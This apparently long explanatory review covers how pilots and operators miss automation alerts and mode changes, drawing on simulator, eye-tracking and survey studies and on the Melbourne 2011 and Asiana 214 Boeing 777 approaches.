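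The researchers deliberately did not tell the controllers about the tint, and 11 of the 22 did not understand it. Some thought it was a fault in the software or the screen, and others thought the experimenters were trying to distract them. With the tint, these 11 detected 47.0% of the alerts, while those who understood it detected 91.7%. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers need training in what the tint means. That seems right, but the gap may overstate how much understanding the tint helped. The researchers sorted the controllers by interviewing them afterwards, and a controller who was already catching most of the alerts had more chances to work out that the tint accompanied them.

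The flash was meant to explain a problem, but for half the controllers it was itself an automation surprise. The robot's countermeasure avoided this by showing a sentence after the blank.

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a newer system that decides when to intervene. They had 25 military students command a simulated convoy escort with three drones while an eye tracker followed their gaze over the main map display. When a drone was lost or the convoy entered a threatened area, the display added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the commander did not attend to the event within three seconds. The students performed better with the system than without it, and 88% of them did not notice the cues.

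Jei and colleagues count this as a success, because an aid that nobody notices is not annoying. But they compared it with a display that had no such cues, so they could not tell whether waiting for the eye tracker is better than showing the cues every time. Because of inattentional blindness, a commander may also look straight at a change without taking it in, and the system would then withhold a cue the commander needed.

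### Would a sound have helped?

Dehais and colleagues used only visual warnings because they wanted to study visual attention. Outside such a study, a designer would probably add a sound, which reaches operators wherever they are looking. But people who are busy enough can also miss clearly audible sounds, a failure known as inattentional deafness.

*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* describes the main flight-simulator study. Twenty-eight pilots made landings during which an alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear. All of them noticed it in calm weather, but 11 (39.3%) missed it in windshear, an abrupt change in the wind that makes landing dangerous. Some pilots even tried to land with the wheels up, according to *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014), an account by Université Laval, one of the universities involved. In a simulator study by members of the same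 group, Labedan, Menant and colleagues found that eight of 14 pilots did not report the alarm.

Only 36% of the pilots who flew the windshear landing first noticed the alarm, compared with 79% of those who had already made the calm landing. Hearing the alarm once in easy conditions seems to have prepared them for it, though they had also had more practice in the simulator. The robot's operators had rehearsed their warning too, but most still missed it. Rehearsal may help more with a sound than with an icon, because people have to look at an icon to notice it.

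Other researchers have recorded brain activity to learn how the brain processes missed sounds. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots flew a moving simulator while listening for a rare alarm among more common tones, and missed 57.7% of the alarms when the flying was hard. Visual dominance, a tendency to favour sight over hearing, was the only trait that predicted who would miss them. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people missed between 0.53% and 68.64% of the tones. They missed more, and their brain responses to the tones weakened, as the flying task grew harder and as the number of different tones increased.

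The weaker response fits a bottleneck, in which a demanding task leaves too little capacity to process a sound. It does not prove that people could not hear the alarms, because giving the tones low priority could also weaken the response. In *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, a brain-scanning study using a simulated air race, the experimenters told participants to focus on the difficult flying and press a button when an alarm sounded, so some misses in such experiments may reflect the instructions. The tones also recur often and have no consequences for the flight. The windshear study recorded fewer misses but is a better guide to real alarms, because its pilots had a strong reason to act on the alarm they heard.

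Evidence from other settings is mixed. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, and only seven noticed it during a harder one. Another team then ran four experiments using listening tasks and found no such effect. *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, published in December 2025, found that a simultaneous visual memory task did not make people worse at detecting well-designed alerts. Memorising images is much less distracting than landing in windshear, and people in a listening experiment know that alerts are coming. Still, the result suggests that the design of the sound matters, and that being busy does not always stop people from noticing it.

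Recent attempts to reduce missed alarms have targeted both the listener and the sound. In *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) first tested 84 students who repeatedly decided whether to land a simulated aircraft while listening for an alarm. Students who were good at continually updating what they held in memory detected the alarm better, but those who could only store more did not. In a second experiment, memory training combined with a weak electric current through the scalp improved detection. None of the participants were trained pilots, and an airline would find it much easier to change an alarm than to give its crews this training and stimulation.

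*Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) takes the simpler approach of using rough-sounding alarms. A sound is rough when its intensity changes between 40 and 100 times a second, as in a scream or a baby's cry, according to the University of Geneva's *The brain stays tuned, even while asleep*. People locate rough screams faster and more accurately than smooth voices, according to *Rough is salient*, but they also find rough sounds more unpleasant. This could make the alarm less effective, because harsh alarms can raise pilots' stress, and many pilots try to silence the noise before they have worked out what it means, according to *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*

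## Airline pilots and autopilot modes: simulator, eye-tracking and survey studies

The Toulouse robot either drove itself or followed the joystick, and a label on the screen flashed when control changed. A typical airliner autopilot has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height, according to a 2004 Boeing report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008), and a strip of short text on each pilot's main display shows which are active. Many of the surprises that pilots describe come from the autopilot keeping within a limit, such as a safe airspeed or an altitude the crew forgot to change.

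### How an airliner changes modes

The flight management system is the set of computers that can steer an airliner along a planned route from shortly after takeoff to landing. When pilots have time, they type the route into its keyboard unit, with the altitudes and speeds they want along it. When an air traffic controller asks for a quick change, the pilots dial a single heading, speed or altitude into a panel of knobs and buttons called the mode control panel. They also choose a mode, which determines how the aircraft reaches these targets.

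In vertical navigation mode, the aircraft climbs and descends along the programmed route without further commands. In vertical speed mode, it holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot has set. The autothrottle, which moves the throttle levers, has its own modes.

If a pilot in vertical speed mode requests too steep a climb, the aircraft slows down. When its speed leaves the target range, the system switches to a mode called level change without any input from the pilot. This mode maintains a safe speed instead of the requested rate of climb.

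The mode annunciator is a strip of text that shows the autopilot modes as abbreviations, such as "VNAV PTH", which means the aircraft is following its programmed vertical path. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a new entry. The annunciator shows the mode's name but not why it changed or what the aircraft will do next, so pilots have to supply that from memory.

Pilots also have to anticipate changes that the system will make by itself, which Hutchins counts as part of mode management in *The integrated mode management interface*. The Flight Safety Foundation advises that pilots should always be able to say what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. Yet according to the Boeing report, pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes, despite the green box.

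### What surprised Boeing 737 pilots

In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 crews, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods began their research by giving 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline a questionnaire with the same two statements. They also asked the pilots to describe the surprises.

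Only 135 pilots replied. Of the 104 who had not previously flown a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, 72% said the automation still surprised them and 54% said they did not understand some of its modes or features. Among the 19 who had flown one before, the figures were 42% and 11%. Pilots with an experience to report were probably more likely to reply, so the descriptions are more valuable than the percentages.

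The largest group of descriptions concerned vertical navigation. Many pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell whether the aircraft was following it. In one case, controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started its descent, it stayed level. While the crew worked out why, the aircraft's speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, and this set off an alert at air traffic control.

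Some surprises came from a protective rule that stops vertical navigation from taking the aircraft below the altitude dialled into the mode control panel, even if the programmed route requires it. If the pilots forget to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft passes its descent point and slows down. Some pilots had not realised that the panel overrides the program. The panel's altitude is always in view, but the programmed targets may be several pages deep in the keyboard unit's display.

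Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. Pilots also filed 54 reports about data the computer would not accept. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked on one aircraft could fail on another.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. Within a few sessions, the crews could carry out standard tasks by following what the researchers call "recipes". Their later mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system affect one another. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge when asked about an aborted one.

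### Twenty pilots between Los Angeles and San Francisco

Sarter and Woods built these difficulties into a one-hour simulated flight to test them directly. Fourteen of the 20 participants were airline pilots with about 1,000 hours each in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor played the other pilot and the controller. During the flight, the researchers assigned tasks, introduced failures, and asked questions when the pilot was not busy.

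Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse when a task depended on knowing what the automation would do next.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the autothrottle's two main annunciations during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
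| Explain how to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |
| Start an automatic approach | 8 did not lower the selected altitude first, so the aircraft stayed level |

The takeoff question matters because the autothrottle controls the thrust levers below 64 knots. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again. Two pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them back. Still, all 20 pilots were only describing the procedure, and some might have reacted correctly if they had felt the levers move.

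The eight pilots who started the approach incorrectly were in much the same position as the barn drone's operator. They were surprised when their aircraft did not descend, but it was holding an altitude they had selected themselves.

Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the beam's pointer and the steering bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a problem. A blank space is hard to notice for the same reason that the silent policy display at Cardigan Bay was hard to interpret.

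Pilots also entered new targets without engaging a mode to pursue them, and then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots treated the system like a human colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to go there.

They attribute most of the difficulties to gaps in pilots' mental models of the automation and to weak feedback from it, and each makes the other worse. A pilot who gets little feedback has few chances to discover a misunderstanding, and can go years without doing so by relying on a few familiar methods. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

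The researchers chose events they already knew to be troublesome, so their results do not show how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights. The instructor in the other seat was also part of the experiment, and a real colleague might have caught some of the errors.

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), Johnson and Pritchett tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode they had not selected. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 failed to detect this before the aircraft was significantly off the correct path. These two modes also share a display in the airliner described in the first section. The pilots probably believed they knew which mode they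 were in and did not check. A gap in knowledge is a less likely explanation, because any airline pilot knows that a steep descent close to the ground is dangerous.

Sarter and Woods later collected accounts of automation surprises from Airbus A320 pilots. Earlier studies had covered only the first generation of glass cockpits, whose makers had followed similar ideas. The A320's automation had more authority to act by itself and offered more ways to enter a mode by accident. For example, a pilot could enter "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the system ignores programmed altitude limits, in three ways. The obvious one was to pull the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude. The others were to pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in "expedite" mode, or to select a lower altitude while it was levelling off, as happened before the Bangalore crash.

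### Looking at the annunciator without understanding it

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the annunciator, or may have looked at it without understanding it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking in an experiment to distinguish the two. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Controllers changed the runway, the altitudes and the route, which took the aircraft out of vertical navigation, and the pilot had to restore it. Three times, the experimenters made the annunciator show a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice.

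The clearest result comes from the cruise, where the experimenters arranged for the aircraft to be in a mode labelled "VNAV ALT", which holds altitude and does not begin the descent at the planned point. To descend on time, the pilot had to change the mode to "VNAV PTH". Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots did so. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label but did not act. Many of those whose aircraft then failed to descend said they did not understand why.

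These nine pilots may have read the label as "VNAV" and missed the last three letters, or they may have read all of it without knowing what "ALT" implied. Eye tracking cannot show which explanation applied to each pilot, because people can look at one thing while thinking about another. The researchers therefore also tested the pilots on how each mode behaves.

The pilots spent much more time watching basic measures such as speed and altitude than the annunciator. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Their focus makes some sense, because speed and altitude determine whether the aircraft is safe at that moment. But a wrong mode may not affect either for half an hour, and by the time the altitude looks wrong, the aircraft has already missed its descent.

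The 747 pilots flew with an experimenter in the other seat. In an airline crew, one pilot flies and the other monitors, and according to *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017), researchers had paid very little attention to the monitoring pilot.

NASA tracked the eyes of both pilots in a 2013 experiment. Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck* covers more than 230 approaches to Memphis that ten airline crews flew in a simulator modelled largely on the Boeing 787. The monitoring pilot looked at the annunciator about once every four seconds on average, and the flying pilot about once every nine and a half, mostly in short glances. But in the ten seconds around an autopilot mode change, pilots looked at it slightly less than during the rest of the flight.

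Half of that ten-second period came before the change, when pilots had no special reason to look, so the comparison may hide a small increase afterwards. Still, it suggests that the change itself did not prompt them to look. A pilot who looks four seconds later sees only the new mode and has to remember the old one to know that it changed. Dill and Young found no significant effect on safety in these flights, but suggested that mode changes may need a more noticeable signal.

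The same experiment included 27 flights in which another aircraft moved into the crew's path. On 13 of them the crew said nothing about it while the conflict was developing, and on six of those they never mentioned it. At least one pilot was looking at the traffic display for about 27% of that time, in glances averaging 3.5 to 4 seconds. Dill and Young regard this as apparent inattentional blindness, but silence is imperfect evidence of that, since some crews may have seen the other aircraft and taken it for normal traffic. Almost every crew detected the other aircraft in one version of the scenario, and almost none did in another.

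### Asking pilots to explain the machine

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe used a questionnaire rather than a simulator to find out what pilots know about the automation. They gave airline pilots written accounts of events in which a properly working autopilot had surprised its crew, and asked what had caused the events. They collected 202 questionnaires and could use 178. Every pilot explained the takeoff event, and half of them explained each of the other events.

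| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam it was meant to join | It approached too fast or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83.1% |
| Kept climbing when given a new, lower altitude | It had already begun to capture the old altitude and ignored the new one | 49.4% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff when told to turn | It does not accept turns below a certain height | 48.3% |
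| Flew on when given a new runway | The change left a gap in the route, so it kept its last heading | 29.2% |
| Missed altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | It depended on its position, speed and height, in calculations the pilot cannot see | 21.3% |

Pilots did best on the event that could also happen when flying by hand, and worst on the two that depend on calculations inside the flight management computer. In the takeoff event, a simple example of a hidden constraint, the pilot wants to turn away from a hill, but the autopilot does not start the turn until the aircraft reaches a certain height. On most aircraft, the cockpit does not display this height and the crew cannot change it. About half of the pilots could not give a consistently acceptable explanation for this event.

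The captains averaged 10,854 flying hours and the first officers 2,418, but rank, flying hours, years of flying and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict the quality of the answers. Fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew little or very little about automation. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations, perhaps because a system seems predictable to people who understand it.

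The percentages may understate what the pilots knew. Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they were flying at the time, and the researchers counted a blank answer as wrong. But the pilots had time to think and were not flying while they answered, so they may have recalled more than they would in flight.

The result can be reconciled with the Los Angeles experiment, in which experienced pilots did better on several tasks, if daily flying teaches pilots which buttons to press and when, but seldom why the system behaves as it does. Sarter and Woods's experienced pilots were better at choosing a suitable mode and seldom forgot to engage it, yet many could not say how the autothrottle behaves in an aborted takeoff. Such pilots can fly for years without difficulty and still be unable to explain what the aircraft is doing when it behaves in an unfamiliar way.

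### How often surprises happen and how serious they are

Wiener's 55% shows that surprises were common among Boeing 757 pilots, but not how many each pilot had. The incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed do not give a rate either, because pilots choose whether to report and leave out surprises they consider trivial. The reports are more useful for showing when surprises occur and what follows.

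Of the 234 surprises, 55% came during arrival and approach and only 13% in cruise, although an airliner on a long flight spends most of its time in cruise. Late instructions from controllers are one reason. A mistake made earlier in the flight may also go unnoticed until arrival, like the wrong cruise altitude that mattered only when it was time to descend.

In 149 cases, the aircraft's speed or path had changed substantially before the crew noticed. When the aircraft left its planned course, controllers were the first to notice 63% of the time. Only ten cases involved an unexpected mode change with no reported effect on the aircraft's movement. This fits the eye-tracking results, since pilots who seldom notice a mode change on the annunciator will notice it when the aircraft's movement changes.

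Trippe and Mauro describe most surprises as relatively benign, though some have contributed to fatal accidents. Of the 200 cases in which the researchers could tell how crews recovered, crews took manual control in 90 and kept using some form of automation in 110. Even a harmless surprise adds to the crew's work and can lead to another mistake or force controllers to move other aircraft out of the way.

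### A lapse in monitoring or an attempt to make sense of events

These studies all show that pilots miss mode changes, but researchers disagree about what kind of event a surprise is. One view is that it comes from a lapse in the pilot's attention or knowledge, because the annunciator showed the mode and a careful pilot would have read and understood it. On this view, the remedy is to train pilots to scan their instruments more thoroughly and to test them on the modes.

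The other view treats surprise as part of sense-making, the continuing effort to form a plausible account of what is happening from incomplete cues. The cues are spread across the instruments, the other pilot and the controller, and no one person has them all. People keep their account until they see something that doesn't fit it, which surprises them. On this view, the remedy is to provide cues that reveal the mismatch earlier.

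There are two accurate ways to describe the crew that levelled off at 29,000 feet. Judged by what they should have known, they forgot to update the computer. From their own position, they had followed the controller's instruction, the aircraft had responded as commanded, and everything they could see agreed with their plan until the descent failed to begin. The first description suggests giving the crew a reminder, and the second suggests a display that shows well in advance that the aircraft will not descend.

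De Boer and Dekker compared the two views in a field survey and found that their data fitted the sense-making model well. Surveys may somewhat favour that model, because people looking back on an event tend to explain why their actions seemed reasonable at the time. The simulator results do not depend on memory, and they partly support both views. The seven 747 pilots who apparently never looked at "VNAV ALT" fit the idea of a monitoring lapse. The nine who looked and did nothing are harder to explain that way, because more looking would not have helped them.

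Sense-making can also explain some failures to look. Pilots' expectations guide where they look, so a pilot who does not expect a mode change has no particular reason to check the annunciator when it happens. On this view, poor monitoring often results from misunderstanding the situation rather than causing the misunderstanding. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) reached a similar view in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA review for the FAA. They describe monitoring as "sense-making, not scanning" and argue that training should aim at pilots' understanding of the current situation.

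Airlines can change training sooner than manufacturers can change cockpits. Mumaw pointed out in 2000 that new displays would take a long time to have much effect, because aircraft already in service would make up a large part of the fleet for many years. Pilots' courses at the time covered how to operate the automation, but gave little attention to why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Mauro and colleagues propose that pilots learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches that target or fails to. A pilot who knew the last of these for "VNAV ALT" would have expected the aircraft to stay level.

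Better displays could reduce how much pilots have to remember. Trippe and Mauro recommend showing the path that the aircraft will actually fly under its current settings, so that pilots can see a programming mistake before it has any effect. Sarter and Woods suggested something similar in 1993, along with sounds or vibrations to signal mode changes to pilots who are looking at something else. They also considered requiring every crew member, and the automation, to agree to each new input before it takes effect. That would make unnoticed changes rarer, but it would give the crew more to do during the approach, when they have the least time.

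## Two Boeing 777 approaches: Melbourne in 2011 and San Francisco in 2013

Two Boeing 777 crews on passenger flights met surprises similar to those that researchers planted in the simulator studies. Official investigators reconstructed both approaches in detail. In Melbourne, the captain mistook a correct manoeuvre for a fault. In San Francisco, the crew relied on a speed protection that was not available in the mode they had entered, and the aircraft hit a seawall.

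### Melbourne: a level-off that looked like a fault

On the evening of 24 July 2011, a Thai Airways flight from Bangkok was descending towards Melbourne with the first officer flying. The radio beacon for the approach gave the crew a direction but no guidance on height, so the approach chart set minimum altitudes that stepped down towards the runway. The crew used vertical navigation mode, in which the flight management computer keeps the aircraft above these minimums.

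According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Operational non-compliance involving Boeing 777-3D7, HS-TKD* (2013), the crew had set 3,000 feet on the mode control panel. At about 3,300 feet, the autopilot changed by itself from "VNAV SPD", which was holding a speed, to "VNAV PTH", which follows the computed path, to keep to a 3,000-foot limit in the computer. The path at that point was at 3,440 feet, so the aircraft was slightly too low, and the autopilot raised the nose to fly level until it met the descending path.

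The captain had never seen this before. The ATSB suggests that the aircraft may already have been on or above the path on earlier approaches, so any change of pitch would have been minimal. The captain suspected a fault in vertical navigation and told the first officer to select flight level change, a mode that descends to the altitude set on the panel regardless of the computer's limits.

| Time | Event | Height (feet) | Minimum at that point (feet) |
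|---|---|---|---|
| 20:15:47 | The autopilot changes mode and raises the nose | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 20:16:05 | The crew, having set 2,000 feet, select flight level change | 3,250 | 3,000 |
| 20:16:46 | The aircraft levels off after the crew reset the panel to 3,000 feet | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 20:17:04 | The crew set 970 feet and select flight level change again | 2,900 | 1,950 |
| 20:18:48 | The crew disconnect the autopilot | 1,300 | 1,950 |
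| 20:18:56 | The controller tells them to check their altitude | 1,100 | 1,950 |
| 20:19:00 | The controller tells them to abandon the approach and climb | 1,000 | 1,950 |
| 20:19:47 | The crew select go-around thrust | 1,200 | 920 |

The aircraft descended too low because the crew entered 970 feet, their minimum for the last part of the approach, several kilometres too early. Vertical navigation would have held the aircraft at the intermediate limit, but the captain was not using it because he distrusted it. The aircraft sank to 984 feet at 12 kilometres from the runway, where it should have been at about 2,400 feet.

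The original mode change did not trigger an alert. On a Boeing display, the only notice would have been a new label, and the ATSB does not say whether either pilot read it. Reading it might not have helped, because "VNAV PTH" does not show that the aircraft is below its path and will level off. The captain noticed the nose rising but did not understand why. He believed the function was broken and was unsure whether it would work normally if he selected it again.

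The controller's warnings failed at a later step. The crew heard the instruction to go around and answered "climbing", but they were trying to regain the approach path rather than abandon the approach. They took about 50 seconds to select go-around thrust. The airline attributed the delay to the workload of flying by hand and the crew's focus on correcting their path. The captain recalled that they had begun to climb before the controller's first call, but the aircraft reached its lowest point ten seconds after that call.

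He had recognised that they were "really low" when all the lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are on the right path turned red. There is no sign that he worked out during the approach why the nose had risen. On the second approach, he flew the aircraft himself and used vertical navigation.

The ATSB found that the captain had probably experienced an automation surprise, and attributed it to a poor understanding of the modes. It found no organisational or systemic problem and made no formal recommendations. Boeing received a draft of the report and made no submission. Thai Airways added the event to its training as a case study, taught crews more about the autopilot, and changed the approach briefing so that pilots name the modes they expect.

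The new briefing makes sense, but it helps only if pilots know what each mode will do. This captain was probably not alone in lacking that knowledge, since most pilots in the questionnaire study by Mauro and colleagues could not fully explain a comparable event.

### San Francisco: speed protection that was not there

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying the plane had about 9,700 hours' experience, but he had moved from the Airbus A320 and had only 45 hours in the 777. An instructor on his first trip in that role sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from behind. The radio beam that normally gives the descent path was out of service, so the captain had to judge the descent largely by eye.

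According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the crew accepted an instruction to keep their speed up until five nautical miles from the runway, managed the descent badly, and reached that point well above the normal path. The captain then selected flight level change mode, expecting the engines to go to idle and the aircraft to descend faster. But less than a minute earlier, he had set the altitude on the panel to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

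| Moment | What the crew and the aircraft did | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| Within five nautical miles | The captain selects flight level change and the aircraft starts to climb | A new mode label, which nobody calls out |
| Shortly afterwards | The captain disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle enters "hold" | The label "HOLD", which nobody notices |
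| 500 feet | The aircraft descends at 1,200 feet a minute with the levers still at idle | A correct speed of 137 knots, but falling fast |
| About 200 feet | The crew realise they are low and slow | Red lights beside the runway |
| About 11 seconds before impact | The aircraft continues to slow | The low-speed alert |
| About 7 seconds before impact | The instructor pushes the levers forward | |

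AIN's *Asiana 214*, an account in the aviation press, gives the times of the alert and the instructor's response. By then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away. Its tail broke off on the seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

### What "hold" means

The autothrottle uses small motors to move the thrust levers. In hold mode, the motors disengage from the levers, and the levers stay where they are until the pilot or the flight control system moves them. The autothrottle is still switched on but no longer controls speed, like a car's cruise control whose light stays on after it has released the accelerator. This presumably lets pilots set the thrust by hand without pushing against a motor.

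Hold mode's effect on low-speed protection is harder to guess. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member at the time, explains it in an article for Informa Markets. If a pilot switches the autothrottle off and the aircraft later gets too slow, the system switches itself back on and adds thrust, which pilots call "wake-up". But on the 777 in 2013, wake-up did not work if the autothrottle was already on and in hold, so the crew would have had more protection with it off.

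The captain had seen wake-up in a simulator and told investigators he was "astonished" by it. The exception seems not to have been taught as memorably. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, told a Flight Safety Foundation conference that a ground instructor at Asiana remembered warning a group of students, including this captain, about the exception. Sumwalt writes that the instructor who taught the captain's class did not understand it either. Cox and Sumwalt may have meant different instructors.

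### Which warnings failed, and where

Nobody noticed the hold label. Cox's colleague William Bramble said the display had signaled the mode change for ten seconds. The instructor was busy setting the flaps when the captain selected flight level change, and the captain did not call the selection out. Their roles were also less clear because it was a training flight, and the instructor took more of the initiative while the captain deferred to him.

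The airspeed was displayed throughout, but the captain went at least 24 seconds without noticing that it was low, and the instructor about 17. Bramble attributed this mainly to their belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, which left them free to focus on the descent. The captain was also afraid that a fourth red light would make him fail the training flight. When he saw that the aircraft was getting low, he pulled back on the controls, which slowed it further. An autothrottle in its normal speed mode would have added thrust.

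The force on the controls might also have alerted the captain, because a pilot has to pull harder as the aircraft slows. But he had not adjusted the trim, which relieves that force, after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the normal approach speed, so an increase to 22 or 23 pounds was hard to feel.

The low-speed alert failed for a different reason, which was that it left too little time. The crew noticed it, and the instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds after it sounded. An alert can therefore be noticed and acted on and still fail, because each step from display to action takes time. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reported NTSB staff's estimate that wake-up, had it been available in hold, would have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact. That would have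 been about nine seconds before the alert, and the staff thought it might have prevented the accident.

### Crew or design

The NTSB named four probable causes, all concerning the crew: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally turning off automatic speed control, monitoring the speed inadequately, and abandoning the landing too late. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, fatigue, and poor communication between the pilots.

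Before the board reached these findings, Asiana told the NTSB that the 777's logic was inconsistent, that the warning of the loss of speed control was "inadequate", and that the low-speed alert left too little time to recover, according to AIN (2014). Boeing blamed the pilots' actions and their departures from procedure. Asiana did not deny that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but the two companies disagreed about how far the design had contributed to that failure.

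Boeing's case is strongest at 500 feet, where Asiana's own rules required the crew to abandon any approach that was not yet stable. The idle thrust and rapid descent showed that this one was unstable, and a pilot could recognise both without knowing anything about hold. The crew could also judge the descent in other ways, including from a computed vertical path on the navigation display.

The case against the design is that many other pilots misunderstood it. Some experienced 777 pilots called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change. The head of 777 training at a large US airline told Sumwalt that pilots had not understood the exception well before the accident. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in hold, and the captain got it wrong. Sumwalt wanted a redesign and his evidence is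 anecdotal, but the nickname suggests that the misunderstanding was not limited to one pilot. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the accident.

The two explanations are compatible. The crew would probably have avoided the crash by following the 500-foot rule, despite the design, and they might have been saved even without following it if the autothrottle had resumed controlling speed from hold mode. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the pilots had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to AOPA, a US pilots' association. He also said that designers had unwittingly created opportunities for new kinds of error, GBH (2014) reported.

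### What changed afterwards

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, several of them about the automation. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, asks the regulator to require Boeing to improve its training on autothrottle modes and show pilots when the low-speed protection does not work. It also calls for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and for experts to draw up requirements for alerts based on an aircraft's height and thrust as well as its speed. The board urged Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often.

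Sumwalt wanted the board to recommend redesigning wake-up, but lost the vote three to one. The board instead asked Boeing to "develop and evaluate" changes that would keep the aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum. Boeing later changed the software anyway, so the autothrottle now wakes up even in hold.

The update, version 17B, introduced a new fault. FlightGlobal, a trade news site, describes a 777 pilot who abandoned a landing and pushed the thrust levers forward. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it returned the levers to idle and the aircraft slowed. Boeing issued a correction in July 2021.

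The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) required airlines to install the corrected software on 353 US-registered aircraft within 36 months of April 2024. Boeing asked the FAA to delete a statement that "insufficient low-speed protection exists in the 777 fleet" and another about unreliable airspeed readings, arguing that the latest version dealt with other matters. The FAA refused because it had never ordered airlines to install the earlier update, so this directive made the low-speed protection mandatory.

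Work on alerts has moved more slowly. An FAA advisory group reported on low-speed alerts in 2011 and again in March 2013, four months before the accident. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) proposes requiring new aircraft designs to give a "timely" alert, or a combination of alert and automatic protection, when an aircraft in its landing configuration is slow, close to the ground and short of thrust. Under the existing rules, the first compulsory alert might be the stall warning. The 777's low-speed alert exceeded the requirements, but the working group says an earlier or more compelling alert might have improved the chance of recovery.

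The group defines "timely" as early enough for a qualified crew to respond without exceptional skill or alertness. An earlier alert will also sound on more approaches that would have ended safely. The group therefore proposes that manufacturers test for nuisance alerts in ordinary wind, gusts and turbulence.

### "As designed" and "as intended"

Both aircraft behaved as designed, doing what their specifications and current settings required. A machine behaves as intended when its actions also serve the purpose for which people built it and use it. The 777 in Melbourne also behaved as intended, because it levelled off to join a safe path, which the captain would presumably have wanted if he had known where the path was.

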